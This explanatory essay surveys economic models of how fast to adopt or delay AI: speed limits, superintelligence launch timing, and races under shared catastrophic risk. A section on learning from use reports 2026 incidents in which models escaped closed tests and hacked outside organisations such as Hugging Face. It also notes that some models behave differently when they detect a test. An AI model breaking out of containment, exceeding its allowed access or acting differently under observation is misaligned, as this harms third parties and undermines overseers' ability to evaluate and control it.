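This result is sensitive to the discount rate. When damage grows by 3.8% a year and the discount rate is 4%, a stuck sector's damage in a hundred years counts about 82% as much as its damage today. At a discount rate of 5%, the formula gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster-growing technology and 36 for the slower one, which reverses the order. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. They acknowledge huge uncertainty about all these figures, so the model supports a cautious start better than it supports any particular number of decades before full adoption.

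### Why firms adopt too fast

A firm that switches to the new technology gets all the extra output but bears only part of the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a firm bears the square root of the damage, measured in multiples of output. If the damage is four times output, the firm loses twice its output and other people bear the rest. With growth of 2.6%, 92% of sectors would then have switched after 30 years without a disaster, compared with the 29% that is best for society.

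A tax on using the technology could correct this if it equalled the expected damage to other people. For a sector where a disaster would cause damage worth four times output, the tax would start at 71% of output and fall to 19% after 30 years without a disaster. But the government would need to know the likely damage in each sector.

A single tax rate for all sectors is simpler, but it cannot change the order in which they adopt the technology, and that order may be wrong. Disinformation on social media, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can do better than leaving firms alone by temporarily barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors and letting the others choose freely.

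### When harm appears only in use

Gans (2025) argued in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that faster adoption can be right if people discover harms only by using the technology. In a 2024 draft, Gans called learning by waiting "lab learning".

Suppose that full adoption yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and that a harmful technology also does damage of 4 in each. Partial adoption scales both down in proportion. The chance that use reveals the harm equals the share adopted. A laboratory would always find the harm by the second period, even with no adoption. The table gives the best share to adopt in the first period, without discounting.

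| Chance that the technology is harmful | Can adoption be reversed? | Nobody learns anything | Learning through use | Learning in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | No | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| 27% | Yes | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 27% | No | 0% | 45% | 0% |

At a 27% chance of harm, the technology does more harm than good on average, and a government that could learn nothing more would never adopt it. If use reveals whether the technology is harmful and adoption is reversible, the government should adopt it everywhere immediately, accepting an expected loss of 0.08 in the first period for a 73% chance of gaining 1 in the second. If a reliable laboratory can test the technology first, the government should wait for the result.

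Learning through use is sometimes a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. In the second row, the government would adopt the technology everywhere if it expected to learn nothing. Because it may learn of a harm that it cannot reverse, it limits adoption to two-thirds.

Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans because they assume that evidence arrives at the same rate however little people use the technology, while he assumes that the rate depends on use. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they accept that society might learn something from early adoption, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

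The right assumption may depend on the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before people use AI. Laboratory tests can also miss how people adapt. Gans suggests that generative AI may demotivate students at first by making assessment harder, but later give them new ways to learn. By contrast, a company can more easily measure a model's hacking skills before release. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by Project Syndicate, Gans recommends running small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, rather than pausing.

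Gans's draft focuses on harms like those of earlier information technologies, not on human extinction. In his model, damage is proportional to adoption, so a small amount of use can do only a small amount of harm. Adoption can also become hard to reverse as a technology develops, because by the time a harm appears, companies may have invested so much in one type of AI that switching is difficult. He therefore wants governments to fund research into alternatives before they are needed.

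### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a firm decides each period how far to advance a technology, through development or deployment, and cannot reverse an advance. It may learn about the dangers both by advancing and by waiting. The firm is more willing to take risks than society, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, who doesn't know what else the firm may learn.

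The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may advance in each period based on what the regulator has learned. The firm may not exceed the cap, and below it pays no tax and receives no subsidy. The regulator sets the cap by working out how far it would advance the technology itself, using only its own information. Good news can raise the cap and bad news can stop it from rising, but it never falls, because the firm cannot undo what it has already done.

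In the second row of the last table, the government can learn only through use. It would cap adoption at 67% in the first period and allow 100% in the second only if no harm appeared. A firm that bore half the damage would want 100% immediately, so the cap would hold it back.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no other policy gives society a higher expected benefit in the worst case, across all the ways the firm might learn and all the degrees of extra risk appetite the model allows.

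The proof first shows that no policy can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by controlling the technology itself, since the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. It then shows that the speed limit guarantees at least this much. If the firm advances to the cap, it does what the regulator would have done. If it stops short of the cap, it has received bad news or wants to keep the option of stopping later. News that stops a risk-loving firm would also have stopped a more cautious society, so society does not lose by letting the firm hold back.

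The second theorem shows that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then among the policies with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator will never have a reason to replace. The others have the same cap but make it cheaper for the firm to approach it. The regulator would later want to remove that incentive, because the firm would stop more readily after bad news without it.

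A firm that only watches for disasters can become too confident. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the chance of harm is 51%. A firm that bears half the damage goes ahead only if the chance is below 50%, so without more information it does nothing. Suppose it then runs a harmless test that detects existing danger 20% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance of harm falls to about 45% and the firm goes ahead. Society would want the firm to proceed only below 25%, so society would have been better off without the test.

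Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, call this "weak optimism" and expect it when harms are rare and extreme, as in a financial crash or an AI catastrophe. They therefore doubt that learning alone makes AI development safe, and cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has argued for gradual release because companies learn from experience. A hard cap stops a weakly optimistic firm from going too far.

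The theorems require a regulator that can observe the technology's level and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be, who should set it, and how to monitor it. AI has no single obvious measure of level, since a company can train a larger model, give it more autonomy, or release it to more people.

The model also assumes that either every advance benefits society or every advance harms it. But AI might be beneficial up to some level of capability and dangerous beyond it. Good results at a low level would then be much weaker evidence that the next level is safe.

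### Which kind of learning AI offers

Some evidence about AI has come only from building and running it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. In the first case, according to ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026), an OpenAI model escaped a closed test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for data it needed to complete the test. Anthropic's models hacked three organisations, as ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported.

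Some analysts told ABC News that the companies had deliberately removed safeguards for these tests and that the models were pursuing goals people had given them. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that models form malicious aims of their own, but better evidence of how models behave when a task is hard and how well companies contain them. Observers had feared such attacks for years, and running the models showed that these fears applied to existing systems.

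A developer learns from running a model only if someone notices what happens. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reported that, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws. Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. In the third row of Gans's example, immediate adoption is worthwhile only if use has at least about a 20% chance of revealing a harm that exists.

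Other understanding came later, from studying what had already happened. OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that by September the company had concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. Reaching that conclusion did not require a more capable model, although the original evidence came from running one.

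OpenAI also slowed its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Like an adaptive speed limit, the slowdown was a response to bad news. But OpenAI set the pace itself, and a firm that bears only part of the harm may slow down too little or too briefly.

Delay also allows progress that does not depend on more capable models. Researchers can examine existing models in more detail and develop theories of how AI systems come to pursue unintended goals. Governments can build institutions to investigate incidents and enforce rules. Some of this work would reduce the danger as well as reveal it, which is a separate reason to delay.

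People can keep learning about AI's effects by using it, even if its capabilities stop advancing. Schools and employers would go on using today's models, and the effects on students and workers would become clearer each year. Gans's argument is therefore a stronger case for using existing AI widely than for building more powerful systems.

However, people may not be able to learn enough about future systems from present ones. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face breach mainly to a highly capable research model that it used only internally. If some dangerous behaviour appears only above a certain level of capability, a long pause below that level might not reveal it. The model's internal use also weakens the case for regulating release alone, since a cap on public deployment would not have covered it.

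A test can also cause the disaster it is meant to detect. Suppose an AI model has a 27% chance of being dangerous and is worth 1 if it is harmless, but has no value until a fully reliable test shows that it is safe. If a dangerous model that escaped during the test would do damage of 1,000, the test is worth running only if such a model's chance of escaping is below about 0.27%. The Hugging Face breach showed that a model could get out of a closed test, though no disaster on that scale followed. An adaptive speed limit cannot remove this danger, because it protects society only if a small advance gives a warning before a larger one does irreversible harm.

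## How long to delay superintelligence while safety improves

Delay can also make a dangerous technology safer. In the valley example, waiting only changes what the government knows. If engineers spent the wait making the dam less likely to burst, the delay could be worthwhile even if the government expected to learn nothing new. Researchers have applied this reasoning in several models of how long developers should work on the safety of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) before launching it.

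The argument for delaying superintelligence while safety improves is different from the one based on option value, which is zero if no possible news would change the decision. Here the planner can choose a launch date today and never revise it. The drawback of waiting is that people remain at risk from other dangers, which a successful launch might have removed.

### The launch rule

Suppose that launching superintelligence would cause a catastrophe with probability P, and that safety research lowers P at a rate of k a year. Until the launch, other causes create a background hazard of m a year. A successful launch ends both dangers. If P₀ is the launch risk today, the chance of surviving a wait of t years and then the launch is

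e^(−mt) × (1 − P₀e^(−kt))

Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk at a rate of kP. But it also adds a chance m of missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − P, which costs m(1 − P). The planner should wait as long as kP is larger. The two are equal when

P = m / (k + m)

The planner should launch once the risk has fallen to this level. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses a fuller version of the rule and describes a 2021 model by Binder that balances the same two dangers. The simple version ignores the value of life before the launch and mortality after it.

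The table assumes a launch risk of 50% today.

| Whose survival counts | Background hazard, m | Safety progress, k | Launch when risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average living person's | 2.5% | 1% | 71% | None |
| An average living person's | 2.5% | 10% | 20% | 9 years |
| An average living person's | 2.5% | 50% | 5% | 5 years |
| Humanity's | 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 39 years |

A hazard of 2.5% a year corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. The 0.1% in the last row is an illustrative figure for the chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity.

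Slow progress on safety favours an immediate launch because waiting achieves little. Fast progress also keeps the wait short because the risk soon becomes small, and the longest waits occur when progress is moderate.

The second and last rows use the same assumptions about technology and safety research but give very different launch dates. If the launch comes after 9 years, an average person has a 64% chance of living through it, and humanity has a 79% chance of surviving. If it comes after 39 years, humanity's chance rises to 95%, but the average person's falls to 37%, because most people alive today would have died of something else.

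### Risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day. A patient with heart disease might accept a substantial risk of dying in surgery in return for many more years of life, or might postpone the operation until surgeons improve.

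Bostrom first compares launching now with never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would develop medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

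(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the assumed medicine. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

The 97% cut-off resembles the ordinary net present value test because it leaves out the possibility of launching later. Allowing for delay multiplies the cut-off by m/(k + m). If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the planner should launch once the risk falls to about 19%.

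Bostrom's table of delays includes the following figures.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

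These figures count a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. Discounting the future at 3% a year makes centuries of extra life less valuable compared with the decades people already expect. If the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, discounting raises the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years.

If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best delay falls from 11.3 years to 6.7, because each year of delay postpones the better life. Discounting can then become a reason to launch sooner. When the risk falls by 10% a year, this happens once life after the launch is more than about 23% better. Even without discounting, many people would value their next decade more than one a thousand years away. Allowing for this raises the best delay from 6.7 years to 8.4.

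The best launch date also depends on how long a person expects to live. Under the simple rule, if the launch risk is 50% and falls by about 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want an immediate launch, while someone who expects to live another 60 should want to wait about 12 years. Bostrom points out that giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually shorten the best delay, since many of them are old or ill.

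### Pausing just before launch

Safety research may become much more productive once the AI system exists. Researchers could then examine it, try to make it fail under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. The longer version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which Bostrom posted on the forum LessWrong, divides the time after developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) into stages. In one scenario, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that.

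Suppose the risk is 50% when AGI arrives and falls to 26% after 1.3 years. Safety progress then slows to 5% a year. At that rate, the simple rule gives a launch threshold of 33%, and the risk is below it, so the planner should launch. The optimal pause in Bostrom's fuller model is also 1.3 years.

He advises reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI is five years away and safety will improve by only 5% a year until then, the best course in his model would be to skip the five years, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

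The case for pausing late is stronger than the case for pausing briefly. Many of the recommended pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which Bostrom assumes that progress slows. He offers these timings as illustrations, and if fast progress lasted five years instead of one, the recommended pause would often be much longer.

Bostrom also models developers who don't know at first how dangerous the system is but can test it as they improve it. This restores option value, because they can launch early after good results and wait longer after bad ones. Testing helps in all eight of his scenarios, but its effect on timing varies. In one, the average delay falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years. In another, it rises from 1.5 to 3 years, and the average risk at launch falls from 15% to 12%.

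### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom's calculations consider only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. The death of everyone on Earth then counts as about eight billion deaths, with no added weight for the loss of all later generations. Most of the criticism has focused on this choice. The choice is surprising because Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that future generations matter enormously.

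In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper measures well-being and largely ignores what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He also thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom doesn't discuss. He worries that policymakers will treat the results as advice, while Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

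The replies on LessWrong made similar points. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy life-years misses this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, called the underlying moral view sociopathic. He argued that under this view, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality.

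Bostrom answered that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible combination of views, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He responded to the point about children by saying that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now. Habryka accepted this but replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

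One commenter calculated how long people could delay if they gave some weight to future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model is after eight months, which gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Even a small concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay because life expectancy changes slowly around the date that maximizes it.

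Bostrom's defence is reasonable for an exercise in moral philosophy, but the short delays in his tables are a fragile guide to policy because few people are completely indifferent to whether humanity continues.

Other commenters questioned the alternatives Bostrom compares. One pointed out that AI could leave people in permanent servitude, which may be worse than death. Another noted that medicine might greatly extend life without superintelligence, which would make waiting much less harmful. Bostrom models this possibility, and in the scenario described above, it lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. In the discussion, he agreed that if people could become safe individually and collectively, his approach would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

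### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster economic growth. In one example, he assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly chance of extinction. A year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption to an average American. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. They should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches 10, because beyond that point a 1% chance of losing everything outweighs 10% more consumption.

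In Charles Jones's "The AI Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk", how long society should use the AI before stopping depends on γ, the measure of risk aversion. Suppose the AI carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. If γ is 1, society should use it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a 4% risk. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2%, society should never start, whether γ is 1 or 2.

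Jones's second model has a single risk at launch, like Bostrom's. The table shows the highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never to use the AI.

| Risk aversion, γ | AI only raises growth to 10% | AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, satisfaction from consumption has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption would raise the figure only from 4.9% to 7.1%. The value of longer lives isn't subject to this limit, which is why halving mortality has such a large effect. Bostrom's high cut-offs also come mainly from longer life.

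Jones also found that caring more about future generations can raise the acceptable risk, because those generations would live longer too. In a version with very little discounting, infinite consumption and half the mortality, society should accept a risk of about 91%. Like the 97%, this figure assumes that the only alternative to launching now is never launching, so it doesn't undermine the criticism of Bostrom. A planner who cares that much about the future loses little by waiting. If the risk were falling by about 10% a year, the same planner should wait until it reached about 5%.

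Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out delaying AI until it becomes safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses. After correcting a coding error in 2025, he found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

Jones and Bostrom both treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is the same in both cases. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would justify more caution.

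### When faster progress lowers total risk

Concern for the long-term future can also be an argument for speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a hazard that depends on the level of technology. Faster progress shortens the time that society spends at each dangerous level. If A is the level of technology and δ(A) is the yearly hazard at that level, the total hazard over all time is the sum, across levels, of

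δ(A) / (speed of progress at A)

Suppose humanity faces a 1% chance of catastrophe each year until it reaches safety. If that takes 50 years, the total chance of a catastrophe is 39%. If progress is twice as fast and it takes 25 years, the chance is 22%. If progress stops partway, the yearly risk continues forever and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

Faster progress doesn't help if advanced technology never becomes safe, because a catastrophe is then inevitable at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that wealth makes safety more likely, because people will give up more consumption for safety as they become richer. The risk of catastrophe at any given time may therefore rise and then fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in models of pollution.

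The argument is weaker for danger that comes from the advances themselves. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes state hazard, which accrues with time spent at a level of AI capability, from step hazard, which accrues with each advance to a higher level. If each step has a fixed hazard, moving twice as fast doesn't change the total step hazard, while stopping avoids all later steps. If haste makes each step more dangerous, faster progress can increase the total.

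Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This counts against stopping technology permanently, but it doesn't settle whether to delay one especially dangerous system, because their main result concerns speeding up all technology, including vaccines and other protections. Developers who rush superintelligence may bring its dangers sooner without speeding up the protections against them.

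The launch rule assumes that safety improves at rate k however fast AI advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner usually assume that safety comes from technology and wealth, so a delay postpones it too. They also give an example closer to the launch rule, in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule and sufficiently fast growth in technology makes a catastrophe certain. Bostrom's stages lie between these assumptions, since research continues during a pause but becomes more productive once AGI exists.

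As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the launch risk, so any estimate of k, the rate of that reduction, is a guess. Some delay may still be worthwhile. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50%, the background hazard is 2.5% a year, and k is equally likely to be 1% or 50% a year. A fixed delay of about four years raises the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch from 50% to 66%. If researchers could learn k after one year, the planner could launch at once if it were 1% and keep waiting if it were 50%. That would raise the chance only to 67%, so most of the gain in this example comes from the risk reduction during the delay rather than from learning k.

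Learning whether safety research is working matters more when fast progress is unlikely. A wasted year of delay lowers the chance of survival by less than one percentage point, whereas fast progress would raise it by 35 points. A one-year trial of safety research is therefore worthwhile if the chance of fast progress is at least about 2% and researchers can tell by the end of the year whether the risk is falling.

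## AI races in which every competitor would suffer the disaster

The launch models of Bostrom and Jones assume a single decision-maker. But several companies and at least two countries are developing advanced AI, and one that waits may lose the prize to a rival. An AI disaster could harm all of them, and economists who have modelled such races disagree about whether a large enough danger gives everyone a reason to wait.

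### Why the danger can cancel out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first drafted in December 2025, models two competitors that can each launch a very powerful AI. The leader pays a sunk cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and yields a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each side D, whoever launched. The payoffs are

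Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain from leading:

(1 − 2S)πV − I

The loss from the disaster, D, cancels out. Suppose the winner gets a prize of 100, launching costs 10, and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe.

| Cost of a disaster to each side | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Gain from leading |
|---|---|---|---|
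| 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 500 | −30 | −100 | 70 |
| 5,000 | −930 | −1,000 | 70 |

In the second row, a competitor that expects its rival to launch should launch first, even though it expects to lose 30. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5, above which leading is better than following, to 137.5, above which launching has a positive expected value. If the loss from a disaster is 5,000 instead of 500, the upper limit rises to 1,262.5 and the lower limit stays the same, so a worse disaster widens the region.

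Tan contrasts this with a nuclear stand-off, where a side that does not strike first can expect to survive. The expected damage from retaliation then lowers only the payoff from striking, so the prospect of a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

The cancellation depends on both sides being equally safe. If each believes its own AI is safer, danger makes the race worse. Suppose a competitor thinks its AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. With D at 500, its gain from leading rises from 70 to 120. Tan calls the extra 50 the "saviour premium", and it grows with D. Tan doesn't pursue the reverse case, in which a competitor thinks its rival's AI is safer. If it put its own AI at 80% and its rival's at 95%, it would expect to lose 25 by following and 30 by leading, so it would let the rival go first.

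Tan also doubts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would slow the race. It might convince both sides that D is larger, but D doesn't affect the decision. It could also convince them that a launch is less likely to succeed, which does matter in Tan's formula, but in the example the chance would have to fall below 10% before following became better than leading.

### Making the launcher pay or share the prize

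If only the launcher had to pay for a disaster, the cost would no longer cancel. Suppose a regulator imposes an extra liability X on the launcher if its AI causes a disaster. With no prize-sharing, the gain from leading becomes

πV − I − (1 − π)X

Tan shows that when the liability X is 2D, or 1,000 in the example, the launcher makes the same decision as a planner who cares about both sides. A liability of just over 350 would stop this launch, because the launcher would owe it a fifth of the time and gains only 70 from leading.

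Nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and human extinction would leave no one to collect the money. Tan therefore suggests that companies post a deposit before launching and lose it if they launch without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm follows. A deposit that a company is sure to lose can be much smaller than a liability it will probably escape. In the example, a deposit of 200 has the same effect as a liability of 1,000. Deposits are therefore more practical than a liability of 2D, but they still require an authority that both competitors obey. A government can impose them on companies within its borders but not on a rival government.

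The other remedy is to share the prize. The race matches the planner's choice when the follower's share is

S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

or about 48% in the example. The share approaches half as D increases. Companies could promise this through a windfall clause, a commitment to distribute exceptionally large profits from AI. But military dominance is harder to divide than profits, and the follower would have to trust the winner to keep its promise after gaining the power to break it.

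### When competitors can see each other stop

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a less bleak conclusion. In their model, two firms advance a technology at the same speed until they decide to stop for good. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger comes only from developing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped. They then keep earning from what they have built.

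A firm should stop advancing its technology when the percentage gain in profit from further progress falls to the hazard rate. Suppose that, at technology level t, profit rises by 10/(1 + t) percent per unit of further progress, and the hazard is 2% per unit. The gain is 10% at the start, 5% at t = 1 and 2% at t = 4. The firm stops at t = 4 because a further 2% of profit no longer outweighs a 2% chance of losing all of it. By then the firms have faced a cumulative disaster risk of about 8%.

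The danger makes these firms hold back because either one can end it by stopping. If one firm stops at 4, the other sees this immediately and has no reason to continue alone, so neither needs to fear that the other will pull ahead.

The firms still go further than is in their own interest. If half of each firm's gain comes at its rival's expense, each firm's profit grows at only 5/(1 + t) percent when both advance. If they could commit to stopping together, they would stop at t = 1.5, after running a 3% risk of disaster. Even then, they would not be accounting for the harm a disaster would do to anyone else.

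In this example, a firm's gain from advancing doesn't depend on how advanced its rival is. If the gain is larger when the rival is close behind, Fudenberg and Koh can only set limits on how far the technology will go:

- **Upper bound.** The firms stop no later than the point where a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop too.
- **Lower bound.** They go at least as far as a monopolist would, because a nearby rival only adds to the last firm's reasons to continue.

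The bounds are close together, at 0.51 and 0.59, in one example where firms compete by choosing how much to produce. But with one set of figures for a contest over market share, they are about 1.9 and 3.5, so competition could take the technology almost twice as far as a monopolist would.

The result is weaker if danger remains after the firms stop, as with a state hazard, because stopping then prevents only further increases in the hazard. If the hazard stayed at 2% whatever the firms did, they would never stop, since each advance would raise profits without adding danger. The upper bound also no longer holds if a firm can resume development after stopping, although the threat to resume might lead a rival to stop earlier.

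### Slow news and doubtful rivals

The upper bound assumes that each firm immediately sees when the other stops. If the news arrives late, the firm that stopped loses ground in the meantime and remains exposed to a disaster caused by its rival.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which disaster would strike a continuing race after one year on average. For a firm now earning 1 a year, future profits are worth 10 if both firms stop at once, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does. Racing forever and stopping together are both equilibria if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to discover that its rival has stopped. If discovery is faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, and they still race too far, but by less as discovery gets faster.

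This assumes that each firm knows its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a rival that will never stop, whatever it learns. If discovery takes two years on average, the outcome depends on the probability each firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Either an immediate joint stop or an endless race is possible |
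| Above 17% | An endless race between two willing firms becomes less likely as trust grows |

At a 50% chance, two willing firms would race forever at most about 4% of the time. Little trust is needed because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race.

Faster discovery can make matters worse before it makes them better. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the rival is willing to stop. The next table gives the value of four plans. In the first two, a willing rival stops on an agreed date. In the third, it stops only after discovering that the other firm has stopped.

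| Average time to discover a stop | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Never stop, like the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.48 | 1.45 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.48 | 1.63 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.48 | 1.80 | 1.29 | 1.18 |

When discovery takes three years, waiting for proof is so dangerous that each firm prefers to keep to the agreed date. When it takes one year, each would rather wait for proof, so the agreement collapses. Neither is willing to stop first, and the race always ends in disaster. When it takes three months, stopping first is better than racing forever because a willing rival will soon follow, but two willing firms could still race forever up to 60% of the time.

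With these figures, the problem arises only if the chance that the rival is willing to stop is between about 7% and 12%. So it is a weak argument against monitoring in general, but it suggests that slightly better monitoring may not help firms that barely trust each other.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem

The two papers disagree mainly about whether a rival will stop when it sees a competitor stop. Tan compares leading with following a rival that launches anyway. In Tan's example, each side would get 0 if neither launched, compared with −30 from leading, so a competitor that expected its rival to hold back should hold back too.

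Tan acknowledges that a 2025 RAND study by Lisa Abraham and colleagues found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster would exceed the benefit of moving first. Tan replies that the study describes the choice before a race begins, and that once the race is under way, each side should assume its rival will accelerate. But that assumption doesn't follow from the fact that both would suffer the disaster.

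Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses an example to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a coordination problem that game theorists call a stag hunt. A country believes the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. It should rush if its competitor rushes, but may do better to go slowly if its competitor also goes slowly, which makes this a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, the country would do better by rushing whatever its competitor did.

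The type of game depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. Suppose a country values a world it leads at 100, a world its competitor leads at 50, a shared world at 75 and extinction at 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

| | Competitor rushes | Competitor goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 35 | 50 |
| Go slowly | 20 | 67.5 |

The country should go slowly if it thinks its competitor is at least 46% likely to do so. It would rush whatever its competitor did if it instead valued a world led by its competitor at less than about 11, and a shared world halfway between that and a world it led itself. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma.

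A worse disaster can give the country more reason to go slowly in this game. If extinction were worth −1,000 instead of 0, the country should go slowly even if its competitor had only a 14% chance of doing the same. The value of extinction doesn't cancel out of the comparison, because extinction is less likely if both go slowly. Tan's result is the extreme case in which the competitor is certain to rush.

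Carlsmith adds that two rushed projects might fail for different reasons and so be more dangerous than one. If the risk of extinction rose to 80% when both sides rushed, rushing would be worth only 15 to the country when its competitor rushed, less than the 20 from going slowly. The country should then go slowly whatever its competitor did.

However, some governments or companies may not believe in the danger. They would rush anyway and see no benefit in an agreement, and this situation is worse than either game. Carlsmith also warns that expecting the other side to rush can be self-fulfilling, because it gives both sides a reason to rush.

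### What the heads of AI companies have said

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, replied "I think so" when asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause that all his competitors joined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote both as evidence that the firms face a coordination problem.

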